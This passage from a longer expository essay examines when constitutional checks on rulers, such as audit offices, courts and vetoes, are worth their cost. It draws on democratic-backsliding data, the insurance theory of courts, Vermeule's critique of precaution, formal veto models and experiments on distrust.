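The rule treats a 2 per cent chance of losing 100 as no worse than losing 2 for certain, but people who buy insurance willingly pay more than their average loss to avoid a disaster. Citizens who feel the same way about tyranny would accept a somewhat higher cost than the rule allows. More seriously, nobody knows p, e or L with much precision, so the rule is mainly useful for showing how much the answer changes when one of them does.

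### Whether present rulers are just

The first premise is about what citizens can know, so an honest minister need not take it as an insult. Suppose one minister in ten is corrupt, every honest minister has a clean record, and six in ten corrupt ministers do too. Out of 100 ministers, 96 will have clean records, and 6 of those will be corrupt. A clean record therefore lowers the chance that a minister is corrupt from 10 per cent to about 6 per cent. It cannot lower the chance to zero, because corrupt ministers have the strongest reasons to look honest.

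Howard (2013) goes further in *The Fragility of Justice*. He imagines citizens who wake up in a just society and still worry about themselves, because they know that people make mistakes in moral reasoning and that greed and anger can lead people to do what they know to be wrong. Howard argues that citizens who are serious about justice have a duty to design, and submit to, safeguards against their own failings. He defends a minimal form of judicial review on this basis.

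In Howard's view, a just minister should want someone to check his work, much as a careful surgeon wants a colleague to count the instruments. This answers the complaint that checks insult good rulers. It doesn't show which safeguards are effective, and some citizens may prefer better public debate to stronger courts.

### How often democracies decline

Part of the second premise is obviously true, since all rulers die or leave office. The argument depends on how often much worse rulers follow. The best-known figures come from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which asks thousands of experts to rate countries on hundreds of features of democracy. The institute counts a country as "autocratizing", or becoming less democratic, when small yearly falls in its score add up to more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

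By this measure, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that 44 countries were becoming less democratic in 2025 and 18 were becoming more so. In 2005, 12 were in decline and 27 were improving. The number in decline reached a record 50 in 2021. Of the 44 countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those (54 per cent) have since become autocracies. Another 8 of the 28 joined the list only this year or last, so their declines may still be at an early stage.

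The 54 per cent figure cannot be used as p, because it covers only democracies that were already in decline and excludes countries that recovered and left the list, such as South Korea and Mauritius. As a very rough estimate, if the 15 breakdowns happened over 15 to 20 years among about 90 democracies, p was about 1 per cent a year. This is probably too low, because the count also leaves out countries such as Türkiye, whose decline ended when it became a stable autocracy.

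It is also somewhat uncertain which countries are democracies. V-Dem's best estimate for 2025 is 87, but some countries are so close to the dividing line that the true number could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

Some political scientists doubt that the trend exists. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2023) looked at more objective indicators, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggested that experts might share a pessimistic mood that affects their ratings, or that leaders might have turned to subtler methods. V-Dem researchers replied that their tests showed no such bias, and that coding supposedly objective facts also takes judgement. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng said they had wanted to improve the debate rather than settle it.

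Other measures point to a decline but differ on its size. Freedom House's *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026) reports that global freedom fell in 2025 for the twentieth year in a row. Our World in Data (2022, updated April 2026) compared the leading approaches and concludes that the decline is substantial but uncertain and limited. The political scientist Daniel Treisman argues that global democracy remains close to its all-time high, even on subjective measures. He attributes almost all of the decline to low incomes and young institutions in many of the affected countries.

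If Treisman is right, p varies enormously from one country to another. Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public, published estimates that put the yearly risk of democratic breakdown in the United States at almost 1 in 25 at its highest in the nineteenth century and below 1 in 3,000 by 2016. The figure for Germany in 1932 was 78 times the 2016 American figure, or at most 2.6 per cent, a few months before Hitler became chancellor. Either German democracy broke down despite a low risk, or the model, which is based on income, growth, political history and neighbouring countries, misses much of what matters.

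The table shows how much depends on p, with e at 0.3 and L at 100 throughout.

| Yearly risk (p) | Chance of at least one occurrence in 30 years | Highest yearly cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 45 per cent | 0.6 |
| 1 per cent | 26 per cent | 0.3 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 1 per cent | 0.01 |

Even the lowest estimate of the risk of breakdown does not show that a rich, old democracy hardly needs insurance, because an abuser can do great harm without ending democracy. Nord and colleagues still classify the United States as a democracy and find its elections largely unaffected so far. They also report that their measure of how far Congress constrains the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over 100 years. An estimate of the risk of breakdown would not reflect this decline. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that older, more historical theories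 of democratic stability would have drawn attention to the danger, including in America.

The low estimates also come from countries that had checks. If courts and legislatures help make breakdown rare in rich democracies, a country that abolished them could not assume that its risk would stay the same.

### The size of the harm and the chance to wait

How much harm an abuser can do depends on the power he holds. Lemieux remarks that Hitler would have done little evil as head of the United States Steel Corporation. The third premise is therefore strongest for powers over the army, police, courts and elections, and weaker for the parks budget, where the worst likely outcome is the theft of money that a later government could recover. The harm can also last a long time. Russia and Türkiye dropped out of V-Dem's count of declining countries because their new autocracies had become stable.

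The fourth premise is too strong. Rulers who abuse power can usually prevent others from setting up new checks. In 2024 the Emir of Kuwait dissolved the National Assembly indefinitely, which removed the main body that could have objected. But citizens can often rebuild checks after an abuser loses office. Nord and colleagues list ten countries that are now recovering from a decline, including Brazil and Poland. Five of the ten remained democracies throughout, and three restored democracy soon after losing it.

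These recoveries reduce L without eliminating it. Suppose abuse costs 20 a year. If citizens need five years to remove the abuser and restore the checks, L is 100. If they need only two, L is 40. With p at 2 per cent and e at 0.3, the audit office is then worth 0.24 a year instead of 0.6. Recovery often depends on elections that are still fair enough for the government to lose, which is a reason to take particular care of the safeguards on elections, such as independent election officials and a free press.

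The fifth premise is plausible for an audit office, which costs some money in salaries and takes up some of the civil servants' time. It is less obvious for a court or a second chamber that can block good laws as well as bad ones. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argues that precautions against abuse can create serious risks of their own.

### Checks that fail together

Checks sometimes work very well. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, the National Assembly voted against it within hours, and the Constitutional Court later removed him from office. But in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the American Supreme Court upheld an order excluding people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, although its judges were as independent as judges usually are. Delmas, who discusses the wartime cases at length, still concludes that no country can reliably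 prevent tyranny without courts that can check the other branches. That may be true, but *Korematsu* also suggests that e may be lowest during a national emergency, when citizens most need protection.

A natural response is to have several checks. Suppose a court and an audit office each fail 20 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail only 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). With p at 2 per cent and L at 100, the second check then prevents a further loss of 0.32 a year. If they always fail for the same reason, both fail 20 per cent of the time, and the second check prevents no further loss.

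Most real cases fall in between. Suppose that in 10 per cent of cases a single event disables both checks, perhaps because a president has appointed the heads of both. In the other 90 per cent, each fails independently about 11 per cent of the time. Both checks then fail together in about 11 per cent of all cases, nearly three times the rate if their failures were independent. Someone who examined each institution separately would miss this, because each check still fails 20 per cent of the time overall.

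Shared appointments are only one possible cause of checks failing together. Two checks may also depend on the same ministry for their budgets, or on the same official records for their evidence. In *Korematsu*, the common cause was probably fear, which judges, legislators and newspaper readers all felt after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Rulers can also attack several checks at once. Nord and colleagues found that 73 per cent of governments in declining countries were increasing media censorship, 68 per cent were increasing repression of civil society, and about half were weakening checks and balances. In Slovakia in 2024, by their account, the government took direct control of law enforcement, closed the Special Prosecutor's Office and effectively took over the judiciary and the public broadcasters. Protections that seem separate, such as courts, prosecutors and broadcasters, may all depend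 on the same parliamentary majority.

The best check to add is therefore often one that depends on different people, money and information from the existing checks, even if it is weaker on its own. An audit office that fails 40 per cent of the time, but independently of the courts, adds more protection than a second court that fails 20 per cent of the time, but only when the first court also fails.

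### How a check differs from an insurance policy

The comparison with insurance understates the case for checks in one respect. Fire insurance pays compensation but doesn't prevent fires, whereas a check can also deter theft and may discourage would-be thieves from seeking office. Suppose the audit office lowers p from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent and still prevents 30 per cent of any loss. The average yearly loss falls from 2 to 1.05, so the office is worth 0.95 a year. If we counted only the losses it limits after an abuser arrives, its value would be 0.6.

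In other ways, the comparison is too favorable. A householder who cancels her policy mostly harms herself, but a government can often cancel the public's protection, and it has the strongest motive to do so when it plans to cause the damage. The risk of cancellation is therefore closely related to the risk of abuse, so e often falls when p rises.

A court meant to insure against a bad ruler can also end up serving him. El Salvador's constitution banned presidents from immediate re-election. A Congress controlled by President Nayib Bukele's party replaced judges on the Supreme Court, and he won a second term in 2024. In such cases e may even be negative, because a court that serves the ruler makes his conduct look more lawful than it would with no court at all, and so weakens resistance to it.

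Insurance companies also spread risk across thousands of houses, so that premiums from the others pay for the one that burns. A country cannot pool its risk of tyranny this way, and no later payment can restore the years a prisoner has lost. Most of the value of a political check therefore has to come from preventing harm, so how early the check can act matters a great deal.

### Who guards the guardians

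If citizens cannot be sure that their rulers are just, they cannot be sure about the auditors either. They could appoint someone to audit the auditors, but that person would also need watching. Thomas Hobbes used this regress to argue against any limit on a sovereign. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that anyone who puts the law above the sovereign must also put a judge above him with the power to punish him. That judge becomes a new sovereign, who needs another judge above him, and so on without end.

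Hobbes assumed that power has to form a hierarchy with someone at the top. The usual answer is to have institutions check one another, so that none is above all the rest. The legislature can impeach judges, judges can strike down laws, auditors can expose the legislature's spending, and the legislature can question the auditors. When Lemieux's reader raised the problem of who guards the guardians, Lemieux admitted that it remained and quoted Montesquieu's line about power checking power.

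Mutual checking still requires trust. Citizens don't have to believe that any particular body is honest, but they do have to believe that enough of the bodies won't fail or conspire at the same time, which brings back the problem of correlated failure. If a legislature, a court and an audit office each have a 20 per cent chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is less than 1 per cent. But if one party fills all three, they may protect one another from everyone else.

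Delmas concludes that active citizens are necessary guardians, but not enough without independent courts. She considers the view of the legal theorist Roberto Unger, who emphasises popular involvement and thinks that reliance on judges is a symptom of an unhealthy democracy. In the *Korematsu* period, however, many citizens supported the policy that others needed protection from. Public vigilance protects better against abuses that hurt most people than against those that hurt an unpopular minority.

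Each body in the circle also needs a reason to act. An auditor who is passed over for promotion whenever she finds fraud will find less of it, even if her office is formally independent. Madison relied on officials' ambition to supply that reason, but this works less well when ambition is tied to a party, because a legislator may gain more by protecting a president of her own party than by defending the legislature.

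### Why parties protect courts

The argument so far has been about why citizens should want checks. Political scientists also use "insurance" to try to explain why politicians sometimes agree to them. According to the insurance theory of courts, a party in power dislikes judges who can overrule it. But if it expects to lose a future election, it may protect them anyway, because it will want them when its opponents govern.

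Suppose a party gains 1 unit in each year that it governs without interference from the courts, and loses 3 in each year that its opponents do the same. If it expects to hold office 60 per cent of the time, weak courts bring it an average gain of 0.6 a year and an average loss of 1.2, so it is in the party's interest to protect the courts. If it expects to hold office 90 per cent of the time, the gain is 0.9 and the loss is 0.3, so it is in the party's interest to weaken them. On these figures, the party benefits from weak courts only if it expects to govern more than 75 per cent of the time.

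The legal scholar Mark Ramseyer developed an early version of this theory in the 1990s by comparing the United States with Japan. American parties regularly lost power, while the Liberal Democratic Party governed Japan almost continuously from 1955 to 1993. Ramseyer argued that Japan's leaders had less reason to leave judges alone, and that the judicial system gave worse postings to judges who ruled against the government on sensitive matters.

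Matthew Stephenson later set out conditions under which rival parties would keep protecting courts. Elections must remain competitive, and the parties must care about the future and dislike risk. The judges' decisions must also be fairly moderate, because a party will not protect a court that it expects to rule against it both in and out of office.

Ginsburg, in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, applied the idea to the writing of constitutions, arguing that politicians create stronger courts when they are less certain who will govern. To test this, he compared features of constitutional courts in Eastern Europe with the strength of the largest party in each legislature. The test is simple and covers only a small group of countries, many of which wrote their constitutions at about the same time and with foreign advice. Outside influence probably matters too, since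 the Venice Commission, an advisory body of the Council of Europe, has encouraged countries to set up constitutional courts. Researchers have since used similar reasoning to Ginsburg's to explain judicial independence in Latin America, Africa and the provinces of Argentina.

Poland is a difficult case for Ginsburg's theory, which Garlicki (2021) takes as the starting point for a history of the Polish court in *Constitutional Court of Poland*. The court dates from 1982, when Poland was under martial law and its communist rulers faced no competitive elections. The theory does not easily explain why they created a court at all. It better explains why the court was weak, with parliament able to override its rulings on statutes until the late 1990s. Ginsburg and Versteeg, in *Models of Constitutional Review*, note that nearly three-quarters of the constitutions now in force provide for constitutional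 review, including many in countries that are not democracies, so such a provision is poor evidence that a court can restrain anyone.

Mexico fits the theory better. Its courts became more independent as the party that had ruled for most of the twentieth century was losing its dominance. After a new party, Morena, won both the presidency and a legislative majority, it introduced popular elections for judges, which Nord and colleagues say politicised the courts. Supporters of the change could reply that elections make judges answerable to the public, but the theory would predict this timing. Similarly, in Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government gradually removed checks on the executive after his party won power in 2010.

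The theory raises a problem for the wider insurance argument. Rulers have a selfish reason to keep checks if they doubt that they will stay in office, and a principled one if they doubt their own judgement. A regime that is sure of both its tenure and its justice has neither reason. It estimates that p is close to zero, so almost any drawback of checks seems to outweigh their benefit, and it may sincerely regard the audit office as a waste of money.

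A government that wrongly believes it is just would reach the same conclusion by the same calculation. Citizens can therefore infer almost nothing from a government's confidence about whether they still need the audit office. This is a good reason not to let the government decide alone. A constitution could require the opposition's consent to abolish the office, or votes by two parliaments with an election in between. The parties are most likely to agree to such a rule when none of them knows who will win the next election.

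## What checks cost and when precaution backfires

A rule that makes an audit office hard to abolish protects the office whether it works well or badly. Most checks have a similar drawback, because the power to stop an unjust government can also be used to stop a just one. People who compare checks to insurance consider this drawback modest. Their critics reply that it is often large, and that some checks make the disaster they are meant to prevent more likely.

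Adrian Vermeule makes one of the fullest cases against precaution in *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, a chapter of his book *The Constitution of Risk* (2013). He begins with the view he opposes. Melancton Smith, a New York politician, argued in the 1780s that Congress would eventually become corrupt, so it was wise to "multiply checks to a greater degree than the present state of things requires". Robert Yates, who wrote as "Brutus", went further and held that the people should never authorise their rulers to do anything that would injure them, a rule that would forbid armies, taxes and police if taken literally.

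Vermeule objects to defending a check by describing the abuse it would prevent and ignoring its other effects, though he does not oppose any particular check. In the next chapter, *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, he sets out four objections to this way of arguing, three of which he adapts from the economist Albert Hirschman.

### Four objections to precaution

One objection is that precautions are futile because they fail when people most need them. Opponents of the American constitution wanted to ban standing armies in peacetime, since rulers could turn soldiers on the public. Alexander Hamilton replied that uprisings had already forced Pennsylvania and Massachusetts to raise troops. He argued that a government facing a real threat would stretch the exceptions to a ban or break it. Vermeule thinks the same happens when courts require a president to show clear authority from Congress for emergency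 measures, because judges afraid of blocking something vital tend to find that authority in some existing statute.

In *A Fox in the Hedges*, a review of Vermeule's book, the law professor Jonathan Turley (2015) agrees that American courts have a dismal record in wartime. But he notes that presidents sometimes commit impeachable offences, and nobody concludes that the rules against them are futile. Vermeule's more flexible approach would also depend on the same frightened judges. A rule that gives way in a war may still do good in the years between wars, so futility usually reduces a check's value without eliminating it.

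Vermeule's second objection is that a precaution against one danger can endanger other goods. The American constitution requires the Senate's consent for senior appointments but lets the president fill vacancies alone during a Senate recess. In 2013, in a case about the National Labor Relations Board, a federal appeals court held that breaks within a Senate session did not count as recesses, partly to stop presidents from evading the Senate. Vermeule complains that the court considered only that danger and overlooked that offices would stay empty. Senate practice then required 60 votes out of 100 to proceed, so the ruling made it easier for a minority of senators to keep offices empty.

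Turley replies that acting officials usually do the work while a post is vacant. He concedes that the labour board could not operate without enough members, but points out that the nominations had stalled over a real disagreement about its funding and role. A senator may see such a delay as bargaining, even if the president sees it as paralysis. The Supreme Court upheld the result in 2014 on narrower grounds, allowing appointments during breaks within a session but ruling that a break of less than ten days is normally too short. Vermeule had suggested a similar line, based on past practice, as one of two alternatives. Both sides could therefore accept that a more carefully drawn check may prevent much of the same abuse with less disruption to government.

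The third objection, perversity, is that checks meant to prevent dictatorship can help bring it about. A constitution may let a president, a legislature and the courts block one another. This works in quiet times, but in a depression the public may watch one reform after another fail and come to want, or at least accept, a leader who will override these checks. Vermeule thinks the United States came close to this in the 1930s, when Franklin Roosevelt gained enormous power because he seemed the best hope of overcoming a constitution biased towards inaction.

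Much of the evidence comes from Latin America, where several scholars have linked presidential government to the collapse of democracy. Vermeule acknowledges that the political scientist José Antonio Cheibub disputes the link, arguing that unstable countries were more likely to choose presidential systems. Recent cases are mixed. President Bukele of El Salvador at first faced an opposition-controlled legislature, and in 2020 he entered the chamber with soldiers while demanding money for security. Voters gave his party a large majority the following year. But Hungary had a parliamentary system and no such deadlock when Viktor Orbán won enough seats in 2010 to change the constitution.

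Public frustration with a veto would not have to raise the chance of getting an abuser by much for the veto to do more harm than good. Suppose the veto prevents 30 per cent of the harm an abuser would do, but frustration with it raises the yearly chance of getting one from 2 to 3 per cent. The expected loss is then 5 per cent higher than it would be without the veto (0.03 × 0.7 = 0.021, compared with 0.02).

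A precaution can also backfire by changing how legislators vote. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed that a president's emergency powers lapse unless Congress renewed them by larger and larger majorities. Vermeule suspects that legislators would grant such powers more readily if they knew a harder vote was coming. Even if Vermeule is right, several short emergencies could still be preferable to one that never ends.

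Turley points out that Hirschman regarded futility, jeopardy and perversity as stock arguments against reform. He accuses Vermeule of giving possible outcomes the same weight as likely ones. He adds that a president who broke the constitution out of frustration would face the courts and impeachment. This last reply is insufficient, because a popular strongman would try to abolish those institutions. But Turley is right that a story about how a check might backfire is a poor reason to remove one that works. Anyone who wants to remove it also has to show that the story is reasonably likely.

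The fourth objection is that courts can often deal with abuses after they happen. In 1928, the Supreme Court heard a case about a Mississippi tax on oil sold to the Coast Guard. The Court's doctrine barred such taxes because a state might use them to cripple the federal government. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, writing, "The power to tax is not the power to destroy while this Court sits." The Court later adopted much the same view, and states can now generally tax federal contractors on the same terms as everyone else.

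Holmes's argument holds only "while this Court sits." A tax on oil doesn't threaten the Court, but whoever abuses a power to replace judges, close newspapers or postpone elections can disable the remedy first. Later remedies also require somebody to discover the abuse and officials to obey the ruling. Vermeule himself notes that a system of later remedies makes the injured party prove that harm has occurred. A ruling can also come too late. If a government imposes a tariff overnight and loses in court two years later, some importers will already have gone out of business. Later remedies can therefore replace precautions against many ordinary abuses, but not against attacks on the courts, the press or elections.

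### Weighing every risk

Vermeule's alternative is what Hirschman called the "mature position". Constitution-makers should consider the dangers of having a check as well as the dangers of going without it. Vermeule borrows a formula from the study of environmental and safety regulation, which is to choose the precaution with the largest value of

ΔTR − ΔCR

Here ΔTR is the reduction in the risk that the precaution targets, and ΔCR is the increase in other risks. In an invented example, a ban on all appointments during breaks within a session might reduce the harm from presidential abuse by 10 and add 8 in harm from vacancies, for a net gain of 2. A ten-day rule might reduce the harm from abuse by 7 but add only 2 in harm from vacancies, for a net gain of 5. The ten-day rule is better even though it leaves more abuse in place. Madison accepted this in *The Federalist 41*, where he wrote that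 any power to do good involves a discretion that its holder may abuse.

Vermeule admits that the call to weigh all the risks may sound banal, since hardly anyone opposes it. He thinks it is mainly useful for filtering out arguments that dwell on a single danger. People often write constitutions just after a dictatorship or a scandal, when they may be so keen to prevent another that they overlook other risks.

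One objection to case-by-case judgement is that officials tend to overrate threats in a crisis, so a strict rule set in advance may work better. Vermeule answers that judges can be biased too. Those who remember notorious abuses may resist justified measures, in what he calls a "libertarian panic". He accepts that a fair comparison of these biases might favour strict rules in some areas.

But the biases may be far from equal. The weakest point of Vermeule's proposal is that he deliberately leaves open which institution should weigh the risks. The mature position is sensible advice for a constitutional convention, but it is much less safe when the ministry that the check restrains does the weighing.

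Turley objects mainly that Vermeule neither defines the risks nor ranks them. A vacant office is a nuisance, but a steady growth in presidential power could threaten the whole constitution. Turley also believes that free speech and the Senate's consent to appointments are valuable in themselves, and that this value is lost when scholars describe them as protections against risk. Vermeule can reply that his method allows people to count a violation of rights as a bad consequence. They would still disagree about how much weight it deserves, which his method cannot determine.

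### A model of good and bad vetoes

*Optimal Checks and Balances Under Policy Uncertainty* (Gratton and Morelli, 2021) uses a mathematical model to work out when a veto helps voters. One politician proposes a reform and another can veto it. Each is competent with probability π. A competent proposer always designs a good reform, which benefits voters by A. An incompetent proposer can design only a bad one, which harms them by D, but proposes it anyway because doing nothing would reveal her incompetence.

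A competent veto holder passes good reforms and blocks bad ones. An incompetent one cannot tell them apart and cares only about appearing competent. Voters see what both politicians do. If a reform goes ahead, voters also learn with probability α whether it was good before the politicians' term ends.

This gives the incompetent veto holder a reason to be too cautious. If she passes a reform that visibly fails, voters know she is incompetent, but if she blocks it, nobody finds out whether it would have worked. So she blocks more as α rises, but she cannot block everything, because voters would then treat a veto as a sign of incompetence. The chance that she passes a reform falls from close to π when voters almost never learn the results in time to close to π² when they almost always do.

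Suppose half of all politicians are competent, a good reform has a value of 2.5, and a bad one has a value of -1. Out of 400 proposals, 200 are good and 200 are bad.

| Arrangement | Good reforms enacted | Bad reforms enacted | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| Veto, voters almost never learn results in time | 150 | 50 | 325 |
| Veto, voters almost always learn results in time | 125 | 25 | 287.5 |

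In the last row, competent veto holders receive 100 of the good reforms and pass them all. Incompetent ones receive the other 100 and pass a quarter of them, so 125 good reforms pass in total. The incompetent veto holders also pass 25 of the 100 bad reforms that reach them. The veto therefore stops 175 bad reforms but also 75 good ones, and the benefit of a good reform is more than twice the harm of a bad one. With these figures, the veto helps voters only if their chance of learning the results in time is below about 76 per cent.

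Gratton and Morelli find that a veto always helps when politicians are bad enough (π no greater than D/A) or when nearly all of them are competent. If 90 per cent are competent, the 400 proposals yield 860 without a veto and at least 879 with one. Even a veto holder who cannot judge a reform will pass most of them, because she knows that most are good. The gain is only about 2 per cent, however, so the cost of running a second chamber could easily cancel it out. Vetoes do harm only when politicians are moderately competent and voters can readily see results.

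The model also suggests that voters will want fewer vetoes in an emergency, when delay does more harm than a mistake. This holds only if a bad emergency measure does limited damage, which was not true of the wartime exclusion order that the Supreme Court upheld in *Korematsu*.

An unelected veto holder who cares only about voters' welfare would avoid the problem of reputation. But if she has a strong bias against change, she may do more damage than an elected veto holder. In the example, an incompetent judge who believed that a bad reform does more than 2.5 in harm, when it really does 1, would block everything she could not assess. The net benefit would fall to 250, below the 300 that voters get with no veto.

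The model covers incompetence but not corruption. Nobody in it steals, and no veto holder keeps anyone honest, so it omits the main benefits that defenders of checks claim. But it may overstate the value of checks in another way, because it assumes that the veto holder's competence is unrelated to the proposer's. A party that picks bad ministers may well pick bad senators too.

Gratton and Morelli call it a "constitutional trap" when politicians choose a constitution that suits their own reputations but serves voters badly. When voters rarely see results, incompetent politicians oppose a veto because a competent veto holder might expose them. The resulting system may then attract more incompetent people into politics. When voters usually see results, incompetent politicians who expect to hold the veto still oppose it, even if voters need it, while competent ones want it to display their judgement,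 even if voters would be better off without it.

The overcautious veto holder is one example of a wider problem. In *Over-Accountability*, the legal scholars Gersen and Stephenson (2023) point out that making officials answer to the public can make them serve it worse. Even a rational public may reward the wrong action because it lacks information. For instance, a president who expects voters to see boldness as a sign of competence has a reason to act boldly when he should wait.

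### Designing for the worst case

Gratton and Morelli compare average results, but someone drafting a constitution may care more about disasters. *Executive Constraints as Robust Control* (Besley and Mueller, 2018) takes its title from the engineering practice of designing a system, such as an aircraft's autopilot, to perform acceptably even when the designer's assumptions are wrong. The paper studies a government whose policies are reviewed by judges with imperfect information. Limiting the government's discretion reduces risk, but it can also weaken politicians' incentives to act well, so voters face a trade-off. Besley and Mueller argue that constraints are always better if voters look only at the worst case.

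The two models give the same result for the worst case. Gratton and Morelli note that a founder who fears incompetent politicians and a slow, secretive bureaucracy will choose many checks, even knowing that the checks will delay good reforms. They suggest that this may explain the choices made by the designers of the German and Italian constitutions after the 1920s and 1930s.

Vermeule questions whether designing for the worst case provides clear guidance. If gridlock can produce a dictator, the worst case may come from having too many checks as well as too few, and the rule then provides no guidance on whether to add or remove them. This is a serious objection to adding another veto over all legislation, but a weaker one to letting courts stop a president from closing the legislature, because that power does not slow ordinary reform.

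### Why voters remove checks

Voters sometimes help dismantle checks on their rulers. In 2008, nearly two-thirds of those voting in Ecuador approved a new constitution that strengthened the president. One explanation is that a popular leader misled them. Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Ragnar Torvik offer another in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (2013): removing checks can make a president harder for the rich to buy.

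In their model, checks prevent politicians from taking public money for themselves, but a politician who makes little from office is cheaper to bribe. Suppose a president's satisfaction from money equals its square root, so each extra unit matters less to him than the last. He wants to tax the rich to pay for schools, and would give this up only for a bribe that raised his satisfaction by 2. If checks keep him from taking any public money, a bribe of 4 is enough, because the square root of 4 is 2. If he already takes 9 from the treasury, his satisfaction is 3. Raising it to 5 requires a total of 25, so the bribe must be 16.

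If the schools are worth 30 to poorer voters and the rich will pay at most 10 to stop them, the rich can bribe the president to block the schools only if checks are in place. Removing the checks leaves those voters 21 ahead, because they get the schools and lose 9 to theft. They may therefore vote to remove the checks even though they know the president is a thief.

This reasoning applies best where wealthy groups are well organised, bribery is easy and inequality gives most voters a lot to gain from redistribution. The bargain looks worse once voters think about the next election, because a president without checks may refuse to leave, or may abandon the schools once he no longer needs votes. Voters might do better to attack the bribery directly, with an auditor who could trace payments from lobbyists as well as theft from the treasury. This would make the president riskier to bribe, whereas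 an auditor who looked only for theft would make him cheaper to bribe.

### Whether distrust makes people worse

Another objection to Hume's maxim about supposing every man a knave is that suspicion creates knaves. In *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*, the economist Bruno Frey (1997) argued that people who feel that the law treats them as untrustworthy become less willing to do the right thing unprompted. He cited evidence that Swiss taxpayers evaded less tax in cantons where citizens had more direct say over government. But referendums let citizens overrule politicians, so the example supports trusting citizens more than leaving rulers unchecked.

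Vermeule describes several ways Frey's effect might work on officials. Penalties may weaken the social norms that already restrain them. New penalties may also lead honest officials to think cheating is common and feel foolish for holding back. And public-spirited people may avoid jobs where everyone treats them as suspects, leaving the posts to people who mind less. But unchecked offices attract people who want to exploit them, which works against this last effect.

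In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested the effect of distrust in a laboratory experiment. One participant, the agent, received 120 points and could give up any number of them. For each point the agent gave up, a second participant, the principal, received two. Before the agent chose, the principal could impose a minimum or leave the choice free. A purely selfish agent would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so a principal who expected selfishness would always impose the minimum.

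Many agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. When the minimum was 5 points, they gave an average of about 12 if it was imposed and 25 if it was not. When it was 10, they gave about 17.5 and 23, so the principal earned roughly 35 points by imposing it and 46 by trusting the agent. Most principals in these two versions chose to trust. When the minimum was 20, the averages were close, because the higher minimum offset most of the drop in what agents gave willingly.

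Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the versions of the experiment with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 participants in all. They found that control reduced goodwill somewhat, but usually too little to outweigh what the principal gained from the minimum. The original result may therefore depend on who takes part and how they understand the situation.

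In a part of Falk and Kosfeld's experiment that is more relevant to constitutions, the rules rather than the principal set the minimum of 10, and agents gave more than they did when the principal imposed the same minimum. They seem to have resented the principal's distrust more than the limit itself. An audit office that examines every ministry every year is like a minimum set by the rules, whereas a special inquiry into one minister is more like a minimum chosen by a suspicious principal. Ministers may not react as students playing for small sums did, but if they do, checks should be routine and universal, because a check that already applies to everyone implies nothing about the character of the people now in office.

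### Capable government first

Some writers think the debate should start with how to create an effective government, because a constitution must do that before it can restrain one. In *The Federalist 51*, Madison wrote that a constitution must first enable the government to control the governed, and then oblige it to control itself. *The Federalist 20* warned that tyranny had perhaps grown more often out of emergency seizures of power under defective constitutions than out of the full use of large constitutional powers. The legal philosopher Nick Barber (2018) argued in *The Principles of Constitutionalism* that constitutions should make the state effective as well as limit it. A state that cannot collect taxes or enforce contracts leaves people at the mercy of landlords, employers and armed gangs, who may be harder to hold to account than a minister.

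Checks also need a capable state. A court cannot protect anyone if the police ignore its orders, and an auditor cannot examine a ministry that keeps no accounts. But delaying checks until the state is capable is risky, because a ruler who has built a strong army and an efficient tax office without them has little reason to accept them later.

Checks can also make a government more capable by making its promises easier to trust. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast studied England after the revolution of 1688, when Parliament gained firmer control over royal finances. Government debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years. They argued that lenders had become willing to lend because the king could no longer easily refuse to repay them. Some historians have questioned how much of this was due to the new constitution, since interest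 rates stayed high for decades and a war had sharply increased the government's need to borrow.

The costs of a check depend heavily on its form.

| Kind of check | Can it stop a good policy? | Can it cause gridlock? | Other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Yes, before it starts | Yes | A minority can use it to extract favours |
| Reversal | Yes, after it starts | Sometimes | It may come too late to repair the harm |
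| Sanction | Only by making officials cautious | Rarely | Somebody must prove wrongdoing |
| Disclosure | Only by making officials cautious | Rarely | It achieves nothing unless others act |

Disclosure avoids the most serious harms that Vermeule describes. An audit report leaves the government free to act, so it gives frustrated voters little reason to want a strongman. Disclosure can still encourage caution or posturing, especially if it reveals what officials did but not how things turned out. In Gratton and Morelli's model, making results more visible leads veto holders to block more reforms, which helps voters if the average proposal is harmful and hurts them if it is beneficial. This problem does not arise without a veto holder. Gratton and Morelli also cite a related model in which visible results discourage incompetent politicians from proposing bad reforms.

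A veto slows government more than disclosure does, but it is worth having when disclosure would come too late. Voters who learn from an audit report that a government overspent on a bridge can remove it at the next election, but if the government dismisses the judges who supervise elections, there may be no fair election at which to remove it. A country worried about gridlock could therefore let an ordinary majority pass budgets and building plans, with auditors reporting on the results, and require wider agreement for replacing judges, changing the election rules or extending an emergency.

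## Civil society and intermediate bodies

Special majorities, audit offices and constitutional courts are part of the state, so a ruler who controls enough of the state can remove them together. Churches, trade unions, universities and newspapers are harder to remove this way. People usually call such organisations civil society, meaning the groups that citizens form and run themselves, apart from the government and the family. "Intermediate bodies" is an older, slightly wider term for any organised group between the individual and the state, including cities and provinces.

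A union or a church can restrain a government, even though it cannot veto a law, because it has things the government needs or fears. Union members can stop work, reporters have information and a reason to print it, and priests can urge congregations that trust them to obey or disobey the state. Large companies, including AI developers, have some of these resources too. If the government closed the audit office, a taxpayers' association could hire retired auditors to examine the accounts the treasury still published. But it could not force the treasury to release the rest, and most private checks have the same weakness.

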